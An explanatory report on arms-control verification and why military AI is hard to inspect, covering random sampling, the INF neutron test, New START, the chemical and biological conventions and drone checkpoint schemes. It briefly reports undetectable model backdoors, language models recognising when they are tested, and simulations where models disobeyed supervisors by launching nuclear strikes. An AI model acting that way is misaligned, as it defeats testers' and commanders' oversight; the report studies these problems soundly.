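Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they choose items at random. Suppose a state has falsified 2% of a very large stock of containers. Each container an inspector opens has a 98% chance of being genuine, so the chance that fifty are all genuine is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Inspectors who check fifty containers therefore have about a 64% chance of finding at least one fake.

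| Items checked | 0.5% falsified | 2% falsified | 10% falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% | 65% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% | 99% |
| 114 | 44% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks are good at catching large-scale cheating but poor at catching a few fakes. They suit Paul Nitze's standard, which requires detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, as long as a few fakes don't matter militarily. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans some inspections for a 90% chance of detection and others for only 20%.

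For a finite stock, the agency estimates the number of checks as *n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), where *N* is the number of items, *β* is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and *D* is the number of items the state would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity. If a store held 500 containers with 0.8 kilograms of plutonium in each, a state would have to empty ten to obtain 8 kilograms. Inspectors would need to check 103 containers to have a 90% chance of detecting the diversion.

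These calculations assume that inspectors recognise every fake they examine, and that the state can't predict which items they will choose or swap those items afterwards.

### Telling one missile from another

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. Both travelled in sealed canisters on mobile launchers, and American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the fast neutrons coming out of the canisters. The Soviet Union agreed to allow this, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* recounts. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, this was the treaty's only verification measure that dealt with the nuclear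 parts of the weapons.

In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s and recorded each missile's neutron pattern as a benchmark, and Soviet escorts confirmed the results. At later inspections, the team took measurements outside each canister while the hosts watched and kept their own record. If the readings were within 50% of the benchmark, the missile passed; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Even when every missile passed, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

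The procedure checked one fact, revealed very little about the warhead and did not require either side to trust the other's word. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors later used the detector under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear.

Inspectors also watched production. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked the vehicles that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

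### New START's database and inspections

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Every missile and bomber had a serial number, and the two governments exchanged lists of their locations, updated the full database every six months and reported most changes within five days. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which gave the United States time to watch by satellite.

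Each side could make up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. Within an hour of the inspectors naming a base, the hosts had to stop moving missiles out of it. They then told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design.

Ten missiles is a small sample. If 10% of Russia's missiles had carried undeclared extra warheads, ten random checks would have found at least one about 65% of the time, and thirty checks over three years about 96% of the time. If only 2% had carried them, thirty checks would have found one only about 45% of the time. The Senate committee still thought a few years of clean inspections would be enough, unless Russia became "desperate or profoundly foolish", because the United States could quickly add warheads if it caught Russia cheating.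 It warned that one missile with the wrong number of warheads might be an honest mistake.

Inspection can also benefit the inspected state, because each side is more likely to plan for the worst without inspectors. The committee reported that inspections under the earlier START treaty had shown that some American estimates of Soviet weapons production were too high.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits informally for another year, but the United States did not formally reply, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). President Trump called for a new and better treaty, and his officials want it to include China, which refuses. Russia's foreign minister said that month that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but neither government has a right to check by inspecting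 the other's missiles.

### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

These treaties never required inspectors to prove that an object was a genuine warhead. A treaty on dismantling warheads would probably need such a test, because a state could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. A detailed radiation measurement would show whether a warhead was genuine, but it would also reveal design secrets.

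One solution is an instrument that takes the detailed measurement internally and shows only a green or red light. British and Norwegian scientists built a prototype in a joint project that began in 2007. But both sides must trust the electronics. The host worries that the instrument secretly stores data, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. They can reduce the problem by building several identical instruments and letting the inspector choose some at random to take apart.

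In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids recording the secret. The inspector shines neutrons through a warhead both sides accept as genuine and through the one in question, with a bank of detectors behind each. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the host loads that detector with 700. A genuine warhead therefore gives 1,000 on every detector, which reveals nothing about its shape, while a fake gives a different pattern.

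The host could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which warhead. A set adjusted for the fake will give the wrong result behind the genuine warhead, so a cheating host goes undetected half the time. After five rounds, the chance of going undetected is 1 in 32.

Researchers have tested the idea with metal cubes, but no treaty has used it. An examiner of military AI would face the same conflict between proof and secrecy, and nobody has a reference copy of a lawful targeting program to compare others with.

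### The chemical convention's unused inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague watched members destroy their declared stockpiles. The United States finished destroying the last of these in July 2023. The inspectors still make routine visits to chemical factories.

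Any member that suspects another can also request a challenge inspection. According to Wasil and colleagues, the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the accused state cannot refuse it. The state may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation, and three quarters of the OPCW's executive council can stop a request they consider abusive. As written, this is among the strongest inspection rights in any treaty, but no member has ever used it.

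Governments have understandable reasons not to request a challenge inspection. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the violation, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a retaliatory request. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the lack of requests on great powers, whose protection of a violator makes other states reluctant to accuse it. That fits Syria, a Russian ally whose forces used chemical weapons even after it joined the convention in 2013, but it doesn't explain why nobody has challenged a state without a patron. The OPCW has investigated Syria by other means, including fact-finding missions, and members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. The paper proposes that an AI treaty let unusual monitoring data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

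### The biological convention's failed protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors, and nobody checks the information that members are supposed to exchange each year. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

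The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme, much of it behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Defectors eventually exposed it. According to the Senate committee, the United States could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for possible attacks, although the publicity hurt Soviet prestige and the civilian part of the programme was later dismantled or put to acceptable uses.

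In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification. The chair's 2001 draft included declarations of relevant laboratories and factories, visits to them, and investigations at short notice. That July the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

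Critics of the draft had a point that inspectors could miss cheating. A vaccine factory can use the same tanks and nutrients as a weapons plant, workers can clean the tanks before visitors arrive, and a small sample of germs is enough to restart production. An inspection that found nothing might therefore have given false reassurance. This argument is weaker for a programme as large as the Soviet one, which employed tens of thousands of people, because declarations and surprise visits would have forced its managers to maintain many more lies. The draft might have met Nitze's standard for large programmes but not for small ones, yet members chose to have no inspections at all.

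### Patterns in the treaty data

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms-control agreements. In April 2026 it brought together about 60 specialists and students for two days to analyse the data and draw lessons for AI.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their strongest form of oversight: independent verification, self-reporting, consultation, or none. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The count does not show why they stopped, but one agreement from the 2000s, the 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia, had no verification partly because both countries already planned the cuts it required.

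*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score depends most on the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. It also reflects whether inspections start automatically, how much of a weapon's life they cover, how independent the inspectors are, and what provisions the agreement makes for national technical means.

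| Agreement | Score | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 58.7 | United States and Soviet Union |
| New START (2010) | 56.8 | United States and Russia |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 53.7 | United States and Soviet Union |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.8 | Iran and six powers |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | 36.5 | North American and European states, Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.8 | Open to all states |
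| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.4 | States active in Antarctica, and others |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | 13.8 | Open to all states |

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons. The paper finds that politics explains the outliers better than the weapons' risk does. The highest scores went mainly to treaties between two rivals with similar power, where each side could demand as much access as it gave. The Iran deal is an exception, because only Iran accepted inspections, in exchange for relief from sanctions. A state may therefore accept intrusive checks on itself alone if it gets enough in return.

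The scores are too crude for fine comparisons. The Antarctic Treaty opens every station on the continent to inspection at any time, yet it scores lower than the biological convention, which has no inspectors. A large gap, such as the one between New START and the biological convention, is more believable.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties to two-state treaties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution about 47% of the time, roughly ten times as often as two-state treaties did. Those institutions relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight or nine times as much as states inspecting each other did. All ten promises not to interfere with national technical means were in two-state treaties. An agreement between the United States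 and China could therefore follow the New START model, but a treaty among 100 states would almost certainly need its own inspectorate.

### How military AI compares

Successful verification has usually relied on some combination of scarce materials, objects inspectors can count, signals they can measure, and technology that changes slowly. Military AI largely lacks most of these features.

| | Nuclear material | Missiles | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Military AI |
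|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Yes | Few factories | Some key chemicals | No, germs multiply | Not the software; advanced chips are scarcer |
| Countable object | Kilograms | Yes | Tonnes and shells | Hardly | Drones, but not copies of a program |
| Measurable signal | Radiation | Size, neutrons | Chemical residue | Ambiguous traces | Very little from outside |
| Pace of change | Decades | Years | Slow | Faster | Months |

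Plutonium is scarce, but an army can copy a targeting program at almost no cost. The nearest equivalent to plutonium is the specialised chips that train and run large models, since few companies can make them. However, a small program that recognises tanks can run on a cheap chip inside a drone.

Governments could count drones by giving them serial numbers and exchanging lists of their locations, as the United States and Russia did with missiles. Counting missiles was useful because a missile's threat depended mostly on its range and warheads, which take time to change, whereas a drone's threat can change with its next software update.

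Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that trained experts could check a neutron detector's readings against an objective standard, whereas AI has no comparable method for finding harmful behaviour before it happens.

Evidence after an attack is also weaker for military AI than for chemical weapons. Sarin breaks down into chemicals that a laboratory can identify weeks later, but a bomb crater looks the same whether a person or a program picked the target. Wan, Tefera and colleagues describe the missile strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed 168 people, according to Iranian authorities. They cite a Military Times investigation that identified the likely cause as outdated data in the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, which still listed the school as a military compound. The attacker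 holds the records that could confirm this, as is the case for most strikes.

Weapons treaties can struggle to keep up with changes in technology. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first added to its list of controlled chemicals in November 2019, about 20 months after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors could be working from rules written for older systems. The researchers also doubt that an inspectorate could keep people who understand the newest systems, because international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 or more.

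The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest match to military AI. Wan, Tefera and colleagues agree, since biotechnology and AI both have many civilian uses and a state can develop either with civilian equipment. They go too far in saying that the powers that blocked the convention's verification protocol in 2001 are the same ones now resisting rules on autonomous weapons. The United States led the rejection in 2001, while Russia has been the most obstructive in the recent UN talks.

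The convention also resembles a rule on military AI because both depend heavily on purpose. It bans germs "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so an inspector who finds a tank of bacteria has to judge what it is for. An inspector who finds a program that recognises people from the air would face a similar question, because the army might use it to find lost hikers or to attack protesters.

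Most governments gave up biological weapons fairly willingly because they are unreliable and can infect the side that uses them. Limits on military AI would be harder to enforce in one respect, because armies want AI that works and so have more to gain from cheating. However, the largest AI models need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and these are harder to hide than a facility for growing anthrax.

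## Why software is harder to verify than missiles or uranium

The software that lets a drone pick its own targets can fit on a memory card, which makes it easier to hide than a data centre. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, lists complexity, invisibility and secrecy among the reasons people often dismiss inspections of such software as not worth the trouble. Some of the obstacles are fundamental limits that no invention will remove. Others are engineering problems that time and money might solve, and some exist only because the software's owner has good reason to hide it from a rival. Negotiators need to know which kind they face, because they can fund research on an engineering problem and bargain over secrecy, but they have to design the treaty to work despite a fundamental limit.

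### The same aircraft with different software

An autonomous drone can look just like a remotely piloted one. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that an observer may be able to see an autonomous vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them.

A test flight on 24 February 2026 showed that some military aircraft can now switch the software that flies them in mid-air. The YFQ-44A is an American combat drone that takes basic directions from a pilot in a crewed aircraft. During the flight, a program from the company Shield AI flew a series of test manoeuvres, then the drone switched to a program from its manufacturer, Anduril, and repeated them without landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Both programs were autonomy software, so the drone did not change from remotely piloted to autonomous.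 But an inspector who examined it on the runway would have learned very little about which software would be flying it an hour later.

The U.S. Air Force deliberately kept the software that flies the drone separate from the software that carries out its mission, so engineers can replace the mission software often without putting basic safety at risk. It also wants to avoid depending on a single supplier.

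This obstacle comes mostly from engineering choices. A manufacturer could give a drone a processor too weak to recognise targets, and inspectors could check the processor. But Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the command to fire might still come from a computer on the ground instead of a person. The drone would at least have to stay in radio contact, which limits its range and makes it vulnerable to jamming.

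### Updates after the inspectors leave

Updating software is much quicker and easier than building another missile. Turning plutonium metal into bomb components takes at least a week, but a state could pass an inspection and upload new software to its drones the same evening. Occasional inspections therefore cannot give the early warning that Nitze's standard requires.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest two remedies. Devices on each weapon could monitor its software continuously and alert inspectors to any change, or manufacturers could build the permitted code into circuits that nobody can rewrite. Both look like solvable engineering problems, but armies would dislike the results. If an army fixed an ordinary software fault just before a war, the devices would alert inspectors, and its rivals might assume it was cheating. Permanent circuits would prevent repairs as well as violations, and Ukraine's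 drone makers could not have kept up with Russian jamming without changing their software. An army might accept permanent code for the small part of a drone that controls firing, but probably not for the whole aircraft.

### Copies, and the difficulty of proving absence

The accounting that nuclear inspectors rely on fails for software, and no engineering will change this, because someone can copy a program without anything going missing. A government can delete a program in front of witnesses, but the witnesses learn only that one copy is gone.

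Trained models also spread easily. Lamberth and Scharre report that open-source equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared within 15 months of the originals, and that Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto a public message board. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, but running it takes far less, so a treaty that controlled training would do little to restrict the use of copies already in circulation.

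A state can prove that it has a weapon by demonstrating it, but it has no equally simple way to prove that it lacks one, as the IAEA learned from Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Software makes this problem worse because it can be copied. Inspectors can narrow the uncertainty if the weapon needs something scarce, such as advanced chips. If they know that a country has 100,000 of these chips and can account for the use of 97,000, any secret project has at most 3,000 to work with, unless the country has secretly made or bought more.

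This reasoning works fairly well for the largest models but fails for a small program that recognises tanks, which needs so little computing power that no accounts would reveal it. Inspectors will never be able to show that a country has no copy of such a program, but they might be able to show that its declared weapons are not running one. A treaty would therefore do better to limit what declared weapons run than what software a state may possess.

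### What testing and analysis can establish

An inspector with complete access to a drone's software could test it or analyse the code, but neither works as well as one might expect.

Testing can reveal faults but cannot prove that none remain. If a fault has probability *p* of occurring in each run, independently of other runs, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% sure that *p* is below one in a million, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5% when *p* is one in a million. That takes *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000001), or about three million runs without the fault.

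If each run were a one-hour flight, a single drone would need more than 340 years to complete three million. A thousand computers running one-minute simulations could finish in about two days, but the results would be reliable only to the extent that the simulation resembled a real battlefield. A single fault would raise the number of runs needed to about 4.7 million, and strictly speaking, the tester would have to start again after a software update.

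The calculation also assumes that faults are accidents. It gives no assurance about behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden from testers.

Analysing the code has a theoretical limit. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The same is true of almost any question about what a program will do, such as whether it will ever send the signal to fire.

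Strictly, this proof applies only to programs with unlimited memory. Analysts could in theory check every possible state of a finite system, but the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of components (Donaldson, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026). For example, 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 characters of text, have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

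Turing's result rules out a method that can verify every program, but analysts can still prove things about a particular program, especially if its designers wrote it to be verified. A treaty could put the burden of proof on the weapon's owner and treat software that inspectors cannot analyse as a violation.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

An inspector can search an ordinary program for the line of code that determines when to fire, but a learned model has no such line. It consists of millions or billions of numbers that a computer has adjusted by working through examples, and no engineer wrote a rule for what counts as a tank. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability are trying to translate these numbers into concepts that people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz judge that the field's methods do not yet provide evidence that AI experts would generally accept. This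 is an engineering problem that better methods may reduce.

Testing may also have a more fundamental limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a trained model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect, in some cases even if the tester has a complete description of the model. The result is theoretical and is not evidence that any army has such a model. But it means that inspectors who distrust whoever trained a model cannot clear it on good test results alone. They would also need evidence about how it was trained.

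Large language models pose a further difficulty, because some of them can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) found that all twelve models it examined could do this well above chance, and that the newest model from each leading company did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. It is less clear how much this awareness affects what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would have. This too is partly an engineering problem, because evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but they cannot stage a war to test a model that plans military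 operations.

### Why owners do not want to show their code

Letting inspectors read everything would make their work easier but the inspected state's forces less safe. Harack and colleagues warn that an adversary could use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures. This applies to missiles too, but the danger is greater with software. Unlike a defect in a single missile, a flaw in a program affects every drone that runs it. A rival with a copy of a recognition model can test images on it in private until some of them fool it. If the rival copies a targeting program, it also has a working program it can use itself.

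AI has made disclosure riskier by speeding up the search for flaws. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using AI agents to work through xv6, a small operating-system kernel used for teaching at universities. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices. Although students and teachers had been reading the code for years, the project found 11 bugs in 6,657 lines within 102 days, including some that would crash the kernel.

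Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to deal with every bug that stood in the way of proving the kernel correct, but an attacker needs only one useful flaw. Crashing the kernel of a drone in flight might be enough.

The owner can run the same search first and fix the flaws it finds, which should make old code safer to show. But military software keeps changing, and each change can introduce new flaws. The obstacle here is secrecy, since an inspector could read the code if the owner accepted the risk. Techniques for checking software without revealing it would help, but they are still speculative for weapons, according to Harack and colleagues.

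### What a mathematical proof can add

Inspectors may not need to understand a whole drone if its engineers can prove that one small, critical part of its software works as required. The engineers begin with a specification, such as "the firing circuit never closes unless this program has received a valid command". They then write a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a separate program called a proof checker confirms each step.

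Such a proof covers rare cases that three million test runs might miss. It also reduces the difficulty with learned models. If the proved program sits between the recognition model and the missile, the missile will not fire without a command, whatever the model recommends, so inspectors don't need to know how the model recognises tanks.

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. The best-known example of proved software, a kernel called seL4, has 8,700 lines of code and needed about 200,000 lines of proof and supporting material. Donaldson reports that when its engineers later added one feature, they spent about a person-year updating the proof. In March 2026, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* still described the work required for proofs as substantial and recommended proving only selected parts of a system.

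AI is quickly reducing the human work needed to write proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of xv6 has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. AI agents wrote much of the proof, although the two researchers designed the overall plan and gave instructions totaling about three times the length of their paper. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing a group of AI agents extended a proof down to the design of a chip in a few weeks of evenings and weekends.

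Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because the checker rejects any faulty step. Donaldson also sees growing evidence that AI is good at repairing proofs after a program changes. If so, engineers might be able to keep a proof current even for drone software that changes every month.

But a proof is only as good as the conditions behind it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists them as the property, the model of the system, the assumptions, and the match between the version in the proof and the one in use. For a drone, each could fail:

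- **Hardware:** The xv6 proof assumes that the processor behaves as a published description of it states, and the researchers found an error in that description. A real chip may also differ from its design.
- **Updates:** The proof applies to one exact version of the program. Engineers need a new proof after each relevant change, and inspectors need some way to know which version the drone is running.
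- **The specification:** A checker cannot tell whether the engineers set out to prove the right thing. A drone that fires only on a valid command may still be taking its commands from another computer, or from an officer who spends twenty seconds on each target.
- **Everything else:** Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that xv6 will not do certain wrong things. They did not prove that it will keep running, or that one program cannot leak data to another.

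Engineers can reduce the problems with hardware and updates, but writing the specification will remain difficult. Nobody knows how to define "civilian" or "excessive harm" in a formula, so no proof can show that a drone will obey the laws of war. Proofs suit narrow rules, such as a time limit, a boundary on a map or a ban on firing without a command.

### Whether AI has an equivalent of the neutron measurement

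Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre, think arms control is not ready for military AI. One reason is that no measurement like the INF Treaty's neutron test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. They urge AI researchers to lead in developing the missing tools.

The comparison is uneven because the neutron detector identified the type of missile in the canister but could not predict whether the Soviet Union would launch it. A fair equivalent for software would test whether a drone is running the program that inspectors approved.

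A hash provides such a test. It is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file, without revealing what the file contains. Because it exposes a change to even a single character, it is in one respect much more precise than the neutron test, which tolerated large differences between readings.

Fujimoto and Benz are still right about an important difference between missiles and software. The Soviet Union could not stop neutrons from coming out of the canister, and the Americans measured them with their own detector. A drone's hash, however, normally comes from the drone's own computer, which belongs to the inspected state and can report a false hash. Mittelsteadt suggests measuring the faint radiation that a computer emits as it runs, which would be much closer to the neutron test. Harack and colleagues consider the idea very speculative and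 doubt that it would work against a state trying to deceive the inspectors. A hash is a good test of software's identity, but inspectors cannot yet carry out such a test without trusting the host's equipment.

Fujimoto and Benz also argue that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if armed forces put today's language models in charge of military decisions, because a model might act against its own government's orders. They cite simulations in which models playing national leaders escalated conflicts and sometimes disobeyed a supervisor by launching nuclear strikes. These results are a strong reason to keep such models away from those decisions, but they don't show that arms control in general is unenforceable. Inspectors could count Soviet missiles without knowing whether every general would obey orders. The claim applies best to a treaty that lets a model make decisions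 and relies on it to follow the rules.

The neutron measurement also succeeded because the two missiles differed in a way inspectors could measure. Negotiators could look for a similar difference in military AI. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting the computing power used for military AI because inspectors can measure it, but they say researchers have not yet established how closely it corresponds to the danger.

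Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning all small armed drones instead of only the autonomous ones. Some Cold War treaties took the same approach and limited whole classes of missile, because inspectors would have struggled to tell which missiles carried nuclear warheads. Inspectors could check a ban on all small armed drones without reading any code. But armies would also lose their remotely piloted drones, so they would probably agree to ban only the types of drone they could manage without.

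## Checking an armed drone before and after it is used

A ban on all armed drones is unlikely because around 40 countries already own them and will not give them up soon, according to Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024). A more realistic treaty would allow remotely piloted drones and require a person to order each attack. Inspectors could check compliance before a drone flies, by examining the parts that fire its weapon, or months after an attack, by examining a record of it. Researchers have designed a scheme for each approach, though nobody appears to have publicly tested either on an armed drone.

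### Opening only the part that fires

Mittelsteadt's 2021 scheme relies on the fact that drones usually have separate software for navigation, communications, fuel management and weapon release, with an operating system coordinating them. So an inspector who wants to know whether a computer can decide to fire does not need to know how the drone manages its fuel.

He therefore divides the drone into open and closed parts. In a "verification zone", inspectors may read the code and examine the hardware. A "quarantine zone" stays closed, and inspectors assume that it contains AI whatever the owner tells them, so the owner gains nothing by hiding AI there. The weapon-release system has to be open, while the operating system would normally be closed because armies guard it closely. Inspectors only need to know whether anything in a closed zone can fire the weapon.

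A checkpoint is an interface through which every instruction to the weapon-release system must pass, and it accepts instructions only from approved sources. Engineers can also keep parts of the system physically separate by not connecting them. Mittelsteadt describes a looser version of the checkpoint, the "centaur checkpoint", which might let a navigation AI send a target's coordinates but would block it from sending the command to fire.

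An inspection of one drone might go like this:

1. Before the visit, the governments agree which parts are open, and the manufacturer designs those parts without any secret technology.
2. The inspector picks a drone from the hangar and reads the program in its weapon-release unit. The program is short and contains nothing that recognises or chooses targets.
3. She traces every connection into the unit. If a cable ran straight from the closed navigation computer, she could not rule out that an AI could fire the weapon, and the drone would fail.
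4. She reads the checkpoint's code and finds that it accepts coordinates from the navigation computer but accepts a command to fire only from the pilot's control station.
5. She follows the command back to the control station and confirms that it starts with a button that a person has to press.

The radio complicates the last two steps. An army will want to keep it closed to inspectors to protect its encryption, but every command to fire arrives through it, and inspectors must assume that a closed radio contains AI. Engineers could prevent the radio from forging commands by using a digital signature, a code that only the control station can produce and that the checkpoint can verify. Each command would also need its own number so that the radio could not repeat an old one. The control station would have to be open to inspection as well, because otherwise a program there could replace the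 pilot.

Engineers might be able to prove that a program this small works, but the proof would show only where the command to fire came from. With a centaur checkpoint, an AI could still find a truck and supply its coordinates, and the pilot could press the button after barely looking. A treaty that requires a person to choose the target would need a stricter design.

### Monitoring the drone between visits

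To catch software changes after the visit, Mittelsteadt wants the inspector to take a hash of the code she has read. At the next visit, inspectors would hash the drone's code again and compare the two results. A hash is short even when the text is long. Mittelsteadt ran the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis through a common hash function and got 64 characters.

He also imagines a device on the drone that periodically hashes the code and broadcasts the result. The device would need to read the drone's memory directly instead of relying on the drone's own computer.

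Mittelsteadt proposes monitoring the radiation from the drone's computer. A sensor would learn the patterns that the inspected software produces and alert inspectors to any unfamiliar one. It would not need to read the code, so the owner could keep the software secret. He cites a study funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which this method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time.

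That figure leaves out false alarms. If the sensor wrongly flagged 1% of flights, inspectors would receive ten false alarms a day from a fleet that made 1,000 daily flights. Mittelsteadt warns that ageing chips, power lines and jamming equipment can alter the signal, and that software which keeps learning may change its own pattern. The sensor would therefore be hard to use on a front line with many jammers.

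He also warns that many existing drones are too interconnected to divide into zones, so armies might have to wait for new models. In his view, sending every instruction through a checkpoint could slow the weapon down, and anything open to inspectors also gives hackers more to exploit. He assumes that a state with enough money and determination could deceive the inspectors, but thinks imperfect checks would still make cheating riskier and more expensive. This is a fair defence of the checkpoint, which engineers could build with familiar methods, but it is weaker for the radiation sensor, which he calls theoretical.

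### What the chips in today's drones reveal

If a government refused to show any code, inspectors could look for AI chips instead. In 2021 Mittelsteadt cited a McKinsey estimate that within five years 70% of the chips in AI systems would be ASICs, meaning here chips made only for AI. He concluded that inspectors would be able to identify most systems with built-in AI by their chips.

Five years later, the best-documented AI computer in Russian weapons is instead the Jetson Orin, a small module from the American company Nvidia that combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor. Russia uses it in several types of strike weapon, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, reports that by 13 November 2026 Ukraine's public database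 of parts recovered from Russian weapons had nine entries for Nvidia components. They came from weapons that included Lancet and Geran-2 attack drones.

These finds weaken the conclusion that Mittelsteadt drew from McKinsey's forecast, although they cannot settle whether the forecast was right because they do not show what share of all AI chips are ASICs. An inspector can easily recognise a Jetson module, but Nvidia describes it as an inexpensive model for civilian robots and machine vision, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026). A drone could use the module to land, to follow a target that its pilot has picked, or to pick a target itself. When Ukrainian specialists found a Jetson module in a new Russian cruise missile, they concluded only that it "may indicate" the use of AI, according to Defence Intelligence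 of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026).

Experts disagree about how strongly the lack of an AI chip suggests that a weapon cannot act autonomously. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, considers it strong evidence. Mittelsteadt is more cautious because an ordinary processor can also run AI, usually more slowly, and may be enough for a small drone. Kallenborn's view is more convincing for a large, fast aircraft that has to process a lot of data, and Mittelsteadt's for the cheap drones that armies now use in the greatest numbers. Chip inspection is therefore best used as a first check to identify weapons that need closer examination.

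### Checking afterwards that a person gave the order

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) accepted that inspectors cannot rule out autonomy in advance and proposed checking attacks afterwards. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on military robots. Gubrud (2014) explained the reasoning in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, arguing that it may be impractical to verify that a weapon has no autonomous mode, but possible to verify that a person controlled each use of force.

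For each attack, the army would keep a full record, including the video and data that the operator saw, a second video showing the operator's hands and screen, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The two officers might carry these codes in physical keys, without which the weapon would not work. The weapon would also record events such as a missile launch. Altmann calls the recorders "black boxes", and their contents would stay with the army.

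Each recorder sits next to a "glass box", a device whose hardware and software anyone may examine. The glass box on the control station computes a hash of the operator's record and stores it with the time of the command to fire. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier". The station sends the identifier to the glass box on the drone, which stores it with the time of firing and a hash of the drone's own data.

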